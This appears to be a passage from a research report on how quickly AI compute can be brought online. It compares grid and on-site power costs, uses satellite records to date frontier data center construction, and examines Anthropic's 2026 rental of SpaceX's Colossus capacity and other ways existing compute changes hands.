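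Batteries can also help a site get a grid connection. Utilities plan for the few hours when demand is highest, so a data center that can run on batteries or reduce its work during those hours may not have to wait for every grid upgrade. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these reduced their grid demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Reducing work is easier for training runs, which can usually pause and resume from a saved copy, than for services with millions of users. JLL says that flexible or phased connections are often quicker, but doesn't say by how much.

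Some sites, such as former cryptocurrency mines, already have a large connection, with a substation and a power contract, so a new owner can skip much of the process. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site began as a Bitcoin mine. The owner usually still has to add liquid cooling, backup power and often a new building, because mining machines tolerate heat and interruptions much better than AI servers do. The number of such mines is limited, and an owner who wants more power than the existing contract allows has to join the queue.

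### Speed against the price of electricity

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Newkirk and colleagues tried to calculate when getting power sooner is worth the extra cost. They modeled a training site with 100,000 H100s and a peak demand of about 131 megawatts at 4,317 locations in the continental United States. At each location they simulated the chips, cooling and weather hour by hour, and looked for the cheapest design that would keep the site fully powered at least 99% of the time.

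One study compared the grid with on-site gas and two kinds of solar power with batteries, one using alternating current (AC) and the other only direct current (DC). Solar panels and batteries produce DC, while the grid and ordinary data centers use AC. An all-DC site avoids much of the conversion equipment and its losses, which made it 18% cheaper on average than an AC solar site.

They then added the value of the computing that the site could not do while it waited for power:

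adjusted cost per kWh = (energy system costs + chips × idle hours × $2.40) / electricity delivered

The $2.40 is the price of renting an H100 for an hour. Newkirk and colleagues discounted future costs and electricity by 7% a year.

With 100,000 chips, a year of waiting costs about $2.1 billion. Spread over 25 years of electricity, this adds roughly 20 cents to the adjusted cost of each kilowatt-hour. All-DC solar power cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Permian Basin of West Texas, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. Saving one year would therefore make up for most of the 21.5-cent difference.

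The results depend most on the assumed waits for power. Newkirk and colleagues assumed two years for solar, about four for gas, and two and a half to five for the grid, depending on the region. With those waits, all-DC solar was the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. When they reduced the wait for gas to three years, solar was cheapest in 56%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

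At the median location, solar would still beat the grid if an hour on an H100 were worth only $1.61. This break-even value was below $1 in some sunny regions and above $4 in some cloudy ones. The cost of solar depended much more on the worst five-day cloudy spell than on total annual sunshine, because the batteries have to last through that spell. A site in Colorado and one in Northern California had almost the same annual sunshine, but solar cost 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in Colorado and 61 cents in Northern California. Sizing the systems for a typical year instead of actual past years made them look about 4.5% too cheap.

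The paper makes a good case that speed is worth paying for, but a weaker one that solar is the fastest way to get power. Its figures for grid waits come from power plants connected between 2018 and 2023, which Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge are an imperfect stand-in for data centers. They left out reciprocating engines, one of the quickest kinds of gas power. Some of the safety equipment for all-DC sites is not yet on the market, and nobody has shown that the whole system works at more than 100 megawatts.

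The formula also treats the waiting chips as if the developer already had them. Developers usually receive chips near the end of construction, so one that expects a delay may be able to postpone the purchase. It would still lose time against its competitors, but would not necessarily have $2 billion worth of chips sitting unused.

### Carnegie's comparison of countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled delay from an investor's point of view. Their example is a new 100-megawatt data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and operates for 12 years. They assumed that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that chips are in use 70% of the time and are replaced every four years, and that the real discount rate is about 6%. They averaged two cases, one in which the data center waits for a grid connection and one in which it uses on-site gas until the connection is ready.

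In the model, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion. A one-year delay lowers that value by $543 million, which is more than the loss from a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million), the removal of typical state tax breaks ($338 million) or a moderate tariff on servers ($172 million).

Carnegie's figure is far less than Newkirk and colleagues' $2.1 billion, even though the data center earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. In Carnegie's model, the developer receives the revenue later rather than losing it, and also pays for the chips later. An investor who can postpone purchases should find this approach more realistic. Neither figure measures what a lost year is worth to a government or laboratory trying to reach a capability before a rival.

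The results are sensitive to demand. Raising revenue by 5% increases the site's value by 8.5%, which is more than a one-year delay reduces it. The model discounts by whole years, which distorts the estimated cost of short delays. A six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a one-year delay.

The United Arab Emirates ranks first of ten countries, the United States second and Germany last. The ranking closely follows the estimated time to first operation, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The baseline leaves out the effects of the war with Iran. In a scenario where a long war delays construction by a year and raises costs, the UAE falls to sixth.

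These times are not comparable with JLL's four years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues define the start as the point when a project has its main permits and a plan for power, although in their appendix they say they counted from the announcement or the start of construction. Their times exclude early site selection and permitting and end at first operation. They estimate that reaching the full 100 megawatts takes another year, so an American site would need about three years in total.

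The American estimate is based on 20 projects tracked by Epoch AI. Those powered mainly on site took an average of 13 months to start operating, and those on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and Epoch AI's data may overrepresent unusually fast projects. They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries, which are based on fewer examples. Their American figure also assumes a favorable place to build, such as Texas. The Texas pause began two months after they published.

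### Is power or chips the tighter limit?

In 2024, the think tank IFP argued that electricity was the main technological barrier to building data centers in the United States in particular, because chip shortages affect data centers everywhere. AI might need more than 130 additional gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while forecasters expected American generation to grow by only 30, much of it unsuitable for data centers. The argument looks strongest for a newcomer that wants hundreds of megawatts in one place. Such a company may wait 6 to 18 months for equipment but two to four years for a grid connection, which, unlike chips, it can't move to another state.

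The best argument that chips are a tighter constraint than electricity is that there are more ways to get electricity. A developer can generate it from gas or sunlight, take over an old grid connection, or build in another country. Electricity generally costs less than 10% of an American AI data center's revenue, so the developer can afford to pay double for it to start sooner. Paying more is less help in getting TSMC's wafers, because TSMC doesn't simply sell them to the highest bidder.

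In late 2026, chips are probably a tighter limit than power for a company that already has powered buildings, and for the world's total supply of AI compute. Chips may also be the limit for a buyer who needs only a few megawatts, since JLL still finds small blocks of vacant data center space. For a new American site of 100 megawatts or more, power usually takes longer to get than chips unless the developer has on-site generation or an existing connection. At gigawatt scale, power will probably remain the main problem until at least 2028, because large turbines are sold out and smaller ones are hard to combine in the numbers needed.

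Power could become the tighter limit for the whole industry around 2028, as TSMC's new fabs begin production. If Nvidia supplies 12.4 million GPUs that year, they will draw at least 17 gigawatts before cooling, assuming each still uses at least 1.4 kilowatts. JLL expects the world to add about 97 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds between 2025 and 2030, or about 19 gigawatts a year. Nvidia's chips alone would use most of a year's new capacity, though operators could free some power by retiring older chips.

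Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce, so a Chinese developer's lead time depends mainly on how long it takes to get chips.

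## Satellite and permit records of sites actually built

Satellite images and permits can show how long real projects took, at least from the start of construction, while quotes from suppliers and utilities indicate how long a project should take. The main public collection of these records is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the database covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the world's AI compute, when it opened in November 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI had expanded it to 86 sites and an estimated 44%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the share at 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The 99 sites in the late-November edition had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

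### Reading dates and power from images

Epoch AI learns of most sites through company announcements, the news and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has large cooling machines with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation.

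The Sentinel-2 satellite provides free images about every three days, though clouds sometimes hide the ground. The images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling machine takes much sharper commercial images, which are sporadic. Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators need an air permit, which usually lists their number and size, and permit applications for gas turbines sometimes include blueprints of the whole site.

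Epoch AI uses this evidence to date three milestones: the start of construction, the start of operation, and reaching one gigawatt of facility power. It dates construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. It dates operation from the first sign that the site is drawing power, or from when a finished building has its cooling and power equipment. Without better evidence, it assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time to fit out the rooms, install racks and connect the network. It assumes a later date if cooling or power is still missing. Dates that depend on the 150-day rule can't be used to measure how long fitting out really took.

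Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the computers can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, the estimated total was 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

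According to the specifications, the real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how hard the machines run. Errors have been smaller in practice. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference value in others. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these reference values, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, which have no visible fans outside, so the estimates for New Carlisle depend on other evidence.

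An estimate is much more reliable when it draws on several independent sources. Epoch AI has six for Stargate Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and chose 147. Eight such buildings would draw 1,176 megawatts, close to the 1.2 gigawatts that the builder planned.

### How long the largest sites took

The table measures time from the first visible work on each site. The later dates are when Epoch AI's records first show a site at the milestone, so some sites may have reached it weeks earlier. The gigawatt is facility power, calculated from IT power with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling.

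| Site | Work begins | First AI chips running | 1 GW, as forecast in Nov. 2025 | 1 GW, in later records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr. 24, 2024 | Aug. 11, 2024 (4 months) | – | – |
| Colossus 2 | Feb. 28, 2025 | Oct. 19, 2025 (8 months) | Feb. 2026 | June 15, 2026 (16 months) |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Feb. 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 (16 months) | Jan. 2026 | Mar. 23, 2026 (25 months) |
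| Stargate Abilene | Apr.–June 2024 | Sept. 26, 2025 (15–18 months) | July 2026 | Nov. 1, 2026 (28–31 months) |
| Meta Prometheus | June 2025 or earlier | Oct. 14, 2025 (at least 4 months) | May 2026 | Not by late Nov. 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | – | Oct. 14, 2025 | Mar. 2026 | Not by late Nov. 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Jan. 2025 or earlier | Apr. 16, 2026 (at least 15 months) | – | Not by late Nov. 2026 |
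| Meta Hyperion | Dec. 2024 or earlier | Jan. 2028 expected (at least 36 months) | – | – |

The two xAI sites, which both used existing buildings, had chips running in four and eight months. New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months, and then another 9 to 13 to reach a gigawatt. Abilene took about two and a half years instead of the planned two.

Published dates for New Carlisle differ by months. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024, and its records show no chips running until June 2025. The DataCenterNews article also calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows that the land for buildings 19 to 32 was still bare when the site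 passed a gigawatt the following spring.

Epoch AI's forecasts were too early. In November 2025, it expected five sites to reach a gigawatt by July 2026. New Carlisle was about two months late, Colossus 2 was two to four months late, and Abilene was probably late. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) still listed Abilene's completion date as the third quarter, but by June Epoch AI had moved it to November 1. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta had not reached a gigawatt by late November. Epoch AI estimated their IT power at 676 and 636 megawatts, or roughly 810 and 760 megawatts for the whole site. It had called Fairwater Atlanta borderline, so it may have overestimated the size of that site rather than the speed of construction. The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin began operating in April 2026 instead of March.

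These forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, for sites where much of the construction was already visible. A forecast made at groundbreaking, with the equipment still on order, is likely to be less accurate.

Epoch AI also revises its estimates of what has already happened. In April 2026 it reported that four of Abilene's eight buildings were probably running, but its June data put that milestone in late May. In the same data, it estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May and forecast a million by October. Prometheus was missing from the five largest sites in an early-November edition, which implies an estimate below 637,000. It was back on the list at 770,000 later that month. The estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts in the same few weeks. Some of this increase may come from new evidence rather than new machines. Even a precise date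 in the database could therefore be off by a month or more.

### Colossus 1 and the 122 days

People who think a determined company could build a frontier data center in a few months usually point to Colossus 1. xAI says it built the site in 122 days. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) repeats this figure and describes the site as "erected from scratch". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has credited xAI with doing it in 19 days.

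The 122 days ended at the beginning of September 2024, when the 100,000-chip cluster was complete, so they must have started around May 3. They include the 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to April 24. It shows 25,000 H100s running on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, 131 days after the first visible work. xAI's 122-day claim is therefore nearly right as a measure of how long it took to convert and equip the building.

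But xAI moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory, and not having to build a new shell probably saved more than a year. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* also attributes the speed to the use of existing industrial buildings.

Neither count includes the wait for chips. Epoch AI estimates that even orders much smaller than xAI's took longer to arrive than the whole project took to complete. xAI must have secured most of its chips before work began, or received them far ahead of other customers.

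xAI opened the site on temporary power while it waited for grid power. According to Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, the first mobile generators arrived about four months before the site powered up in September 2024. By May 2025, xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and had asked for another 150. Epoch AI estimates that the computers alone could already draw 278 megawatts, so the grid could supply just over half of what they needed. Satellite images from March 2025 show a second substation almost connected, and a third was due that fall.

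The grid connection that xAI did get may have been unusually fast, like the data center itself. gentic.news reports that a 150-megawatt substation took 97 days to build instead of the usual two and a half years.

The site also needed rebuilding later. In 2025, xAI began replacing its air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September and did not recover until November.

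xAI has since come close to repeating its own performance. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 28, 2025, beside an existing building, and the first cluster to October 19. This took 233 days, but the cluster had 239 megawatts of IT power, compared with 139 at Colossus 1 in September 2024. In both cases xAI added about one megawatt a day. It then added another 707 megawatts at Colossus 2 in the next 239 days, or about three a day. xAI again generated its own power, this time with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. It had bought the site of a former power plant there, which Cleanview says still had high-voltage transmission lines.

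Other companies have been slower, even with existing sites. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's records includes a 28-megawatt data center in Dalton, Georgia. In June 2024, CoreWeave signed a contract with the data center's owner, Core Scientific, which planned to rebuild the site for AI by the first half of 2025. In August 2025, the building still had no cooling units or generators. Core Scientific announced that it was complete about 16 months after the contract was signed, but Epoch AI counts it as operational only from February 2026. It has about a fifth of the power that Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

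A company that already had the chips, an empty industrial building and a source of temporary power could probably match xAI, whose record suggests that 100 to 250 megawatts could be running in four to eight months. But few buyers have all three. A newcomer would first have to wait for chips and turbines, which could easily take longer than xAI's 122-day build. It would also need local authorities to tolerate a large gas plant at short notice.

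### How fast the largest site grows

According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for IT power every ten. These rates are equivalent to growth of about 3.3 times a year in compute and 2.3 times in power. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from larger sites, and the rest, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

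The record can double every seven months without sites going up any faster, because several companies started very large sites at around the same time and these have opened one after another. New Carlisle, a project that began in early 2024, set the record in June 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. A company that decides to build today should expect a wait closer to those in the table.

The trend may also pause. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Growth should return to trend around the end of that year, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, are due. But both dates are forecasts more than a year ahead, and Epoch AI has been too optimistic about dates only a few months away.

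Huawei's Horinger center remains far behind the largest American sites. Epoch AI put its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, then at about 5.5% after raising its estimate for Colossus 2 in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023. The first AI building began operating 20 months later, only a little slower than New Carlisle and Abilene. The researchers could tell it was running partly from the colored streaks that spinning cooling fans left in satellite images.

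The site grew slowly after that, reaching 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, 34 months after work began. Epoch AI expects it to have 351 megawatts in early 2028. The satellite record can't show whether construction was slow or Huawei had too few chips to justify building faster. In early November, Horinger had 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of the compute, which suggests that the chips account for much of the gap in compute. With the chips that xAI uses, Horinger's 170 megawatts would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

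### What the database misses

Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started and only if it thinks the site has a significant chance of being completed. A project that fails to get power or money before groundbreaking therefore never appears. Some plans change later. OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the idea, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project. The buildings may still be finished on time, but a record of them doesn't show that OpenAI had to look elsewhere for capacity.

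The sites that have already reached a gigawatt also make construction look faster than it is, because most of the largest projects began in 2024 or later and only the quick ones have had time to reach that size. Epoch AI lists six other American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program that began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. None was operating in April 2026, and five are due to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, about three years after work began. As such sites open, the average time to a gigawatt will rise even if construction doesn't slow down.

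Satellite images don't show planning before groundbreaking or any wait for a grid connection during that time. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject* dates Amazon's site selection for New Carlisle to late 2022, more than a year before Epoch AI saw any land clearing. WhatJobs is not a strong source, but if it is right, about two and a half years passed between the search for a site and the first running chips, compared with 16 months in the table.

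Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites, so its records underrepresent small ones. The small sites in Globaia's copy of those records weren't necessarily built faster than large ones. CoreWeave's 42-megawatt data center in Norway took about 18 months from the first report of construction to operation. A Microsoft site in San Antonio took about 28 months from the end of land clearing until its first 19 megawatts were running. The building was finished earlier, but its substation was not.

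The ranking of the largest sites depends on how far apart buildings can be and still count as one site. Epoch AI usually groups buildings only if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis that counts several campuses as one site, which puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top. Counting campuses together may be better for a company that can train a model across several of them, as Google has done.

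### The 2023 estimate

The build times in these records look slow compared with an earlier estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) in *Compute at Scale*, a broad study of the data center industry. They wrote that large projects typically take under a year "if best practices are applied", such as using prefabricated parts, hiring experienced contractors and coordinating early with suppliers. Quick permits and nearby power lines also help. They based this estimate on a publication by a data center builder, an unpublished draft report and conversations with industry experts.

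Much of the conflict comes from how Pilz and Heim defined "large." They counted any data center of more than 10 megawatts, and estimated that a typical new one had about 20. A single building at Abilene draws more than seven times as much. Their construction estimate also assumed good conditions, and equipment was easier to get then than in 2026.

Even so, it now looks too short for a newcomer to rely on. The sites in Norway and San Antonio were large by their definition, and took 18 and 28 months. Of the sites in the table with known start dates, only xAI's two had any chips running within a year, and both began with an existing building. These few cases don't show what was typical in 2023, and some ordinary 20-megawatt buildings may well have taken less than a year. But an actor that breaks ground on a site of several hundred megawatts today should expect to wait at least 15 months for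 its first chips to run, unless it can take the same shortcuts as xAI.

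## Contracts and reallocation: how fast existing compute changes hands

Renting chips that are already running avoids the wait for new chips, power and construction. The renter still has to find an owner willing to give them up, agree on terms and move its workloads onto them. The best-documented large case is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 in 2026, which took two to three months from the first reported visit to large-scale use.

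### Anthropic's shortage in spring 2026

Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the company's IPO prospectus. Its supply for spring 2026 therefore depended on guesses it had made by early 2025.

Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026, but in May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was on course to grow 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. The 80-fold figure was a projection. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and that tripling every quarter would mean growing about 80-fold in a year.

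Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported that in April, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. There were also frequent outages. By then Anthropic was already asking its competitors for chips. Its co-founder Tom Brown had visited Elon Musk in late March to arrange a rental, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Amodei also called Meta's head of AI, but Meta decided not to give up any chips for the time being.

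On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have access to more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". It doubled one of Claude Code's usage limits the same day. Two weeks later, it had extended the deal to part of Colossus 2, where it planned to add chips throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

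Neither company appears to have published the date when Anthropic began using all of Colossus 1, but SpaceX's revenue helps narrow it down. One unnamed customer accounted for about $1.5 billion, or 19.5%, of SpaceX's $7.8 billion second-quarter revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* takes this customer to be Anthropic. Bloomberg later reported that the customer with the same label in the third-quarter filing was Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion, but SpaceX charged less before the full capacity was available. Anthropic was therefore probably using a large part of it by the end of June, about three months after Brown's visit. The higher usage limits on May 6 are weaker evidence because Anthropic also credited its other recent deals for them.

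The move was quick partly because Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia chips as well as on Google's and Amazon's. A developer whose software worked only on Google's TPUs would have had to adapt it first.

### Capacity that can leave in 90 days

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June, gives the original terms. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

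Anthropic and SpaceX expanded the deal several times between May and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it did. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, only if neither side leaves early. The agreements are firm until January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the first part of the capacity in April 2027 and the rest by late May or June.

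SpaceX told investors that this arrangement let it take the chips back for its own projects. In November, Musk said that SpaceX would be willing to do so but that he expected the opposite. Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity about as quickly as it got it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this could happen before the long-term capacity meant to replace it arrives. It also reports that Anthropic's spending on short-term compute, which costs more than its long-term contracts, reached $5.0 billion in one quarter. That is almost as much as the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026.

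### Anthropic's slower contracts

Most of Anthropic's other contracts are for capacity that somebody still has to build or install:

| Supplier | Deal public since | Capacity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | May 2026 | About 325,000 GPUs at first, later more | Colossus 1 within weeks, the rest by December 2026 |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
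| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | 1.43 gigawatts at five sites | In stages, with part of one site running by October 2026 |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | July 2026 | About 401 megawatts | 2027 and 2028 |

The Kentucky figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has also signed smaller deals with existing cloud companies, including one with CoreWeave for $6.8 billion. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reports another with Akamai for $1.8 billion.

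Amazon's promise to supply Anthropic with nearly a gigawatt in 2026 is the fastest of the large construction deals, but neither company seems to have published how much had arrived by late November. According to Epoch AI's satellite records, the New Carlisle site grew from roughly 830 megawatts of IT power in March, when it passed one gigawatt of facility power, to 1,037 megawatts of IT power in late November, an increase of about 200 megawatts. This is only a partial measure of what Amazon delivered, because it may have added capacity for Anthropic elsewhere, and some of the increase at New Carlisle may have come under earlier contracts.

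The Fluidstack deal also shows how long new construction takes. About a year after Anthropic announced the deal, Lake Mariner had around 210 of its planned 378 megawatts, even though the site already had a large grid connection from its time as a Bitcoin mine.

Contracts with slower delivery are much harder to cancel. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft almost $45 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver, and Amazon's deliveries run until April 2036. A renter can therefore pay more for capacity that arrives quickly but that it may soon lose, or pay less and wait for capacity it will keep.

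Anthropic's total commitments are a poor guide to how much compute it can use soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November, mostly for computing, but that only $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 2026.

### Why Colossus 1 was free

SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus 2, where it was working on Grok 5, the next version of its model. Its prospectus described the rental as a way to earn money from unused capacity. SpaceX was also about to go public, and a large customer would have made it more attractive to investors.

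Bloomberg reported a less flattering explanation in June, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026): SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Signals arrived too late, the network equipment was aging, and the site contained several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas SpaceX's newer sites use only Blackwell chips. Both explanations could be true, because a site that is hard to use for training is more likely to have unused capacity once a better one opens.

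Mixing chips of different speeds slows down training because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Suppose half the chips in a cluster are twice as fast as the others, and every chip gets the same amount of work. The fast chips would be idle half the time, and the cluster would lose a third of its total capacity. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this makes the software more complicated and more likely to fail.

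For inference, an operator can run one copy of the model on a group of H100s and another on a group of GB200s. The second copy answers faster and isn't slowed by the first. Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX chips mainly for inference.

Developers could still train a model at Colossus 1. xAI built it for that purpose, and the reported delays arose when SpaceX tried to combine it with distant sites. But its size would also make training the next frontier model slow, though the site could serve a frontier model very well. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them worked together at 35% utilization, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 55 days. A run five times as large, which would be roughly the frontier in late 2026 if past growth continued, would take about nine months.

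Inference capacity can still help a developer train models. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, so when it uses the SpaceX chips to answer users' requests, it can use more of its Trainium chips or TPUs for research. This only works for a developer that already has clusters suitable for training, which a newcomer renting the same chips would not have.

### SpaceX's other tenants

A month after the Anthropic announcement, SpaceX disclosed a similar deal with Google. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total. The deal covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Google described it as bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. Google could cancel if SpaceX did not provide the chips by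 September 30. These reports date from June, so they give only the planned start date.

Even Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, was willing to wait about four months for capacity at a competitor's site. The price also suggests urgency, at about $11.50 per GPU-hour compared with about $5.30 under Anthropic's original terms. The two prices are not directly comparable, because the chips may be newer than those at Colossus 1 and both prices include other equipment. But Newkirk and colleagues valued an H100-hour at only $2.40 in their study of power costs, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium too.

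SpaceX also has deals with Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models, and Cursor, which makes programming software, according to the design firm ZURB. ZURB gives no quantity, price or start date for either deal. The Cursor deal, signed in April 2026, included an option to buy Cursor, according to SpaceX's prospectus, so a rental of this kind isn't available to an ordinary customer.

### Moving chips within a company

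A developer can get compute for an urgent project even sooner by taking it from another project. In early 2026, OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, and used the chips for its main services. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the company's formal process to move compute to projects he considers important. Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project.

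The published accounts don't say how many chips were moved or how long it took. The chips are already on the company's network and run its software, so the technical part of reassigning them to inference could probably be done in days. Assembling enough of them in one place for a large training run would take longer.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. If a dollar buys about the same amount of compute for either purpose, moving a tenth of the compute from those uses to customers would have increased serving capacity by about a quarter.

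Moving compute away from customers would be expensive. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers in those six months and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve them, so each dollar of compute it took from them could have cost it almost seven dollars in revenue. A company that believed it was close to a major advance might accept this loss, but customers would notice the outages.

### How much compute could be redirected

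The five leading developers were together using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. Subtracting this from the 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide leaves 6 to 10 million that these developers were not using. An actor that acquired a tenth of the remainder would have 0.6 to 1 million, which is between what SpaceXAI and Meta's AI laboratory were using at the time.

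The owners use this compute for smaller language models, open models from other developers, image and video generators, scientific software, and recommendation systems such as those on Instagram and YouTube. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that their frontier laboratories use only about half of that.

This compute would be difficult to acquire, however. A cloud company usually can't evict a customer before the contract ends, and Meta earns its money from the advertising that its recommendation systems support. Meta's refusal to rent chips to Anthropic shows that even a buyer with billions of dollars may not be able to persuade an owner to rent.

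The share of compute outside the leading laboratories may also be shrinking. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and expand it a third faster than the world total grows. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. A newcomer would then have few other owners to rent from, while the leading developers would have more compute to reassign internally.

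### Smaller buyers

An actor that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand chips does not have to displace all of a data center's users, but by 2026 it could no longer count on getting the chips within days. Startups used to rent clusters from Amazon without a long commitment. Hindustan Times reports that cloud companies now demand multi-year contracts, often with up to 30% of the cost paid in advance. Some also want a guarantor who will pay if the startup can't.

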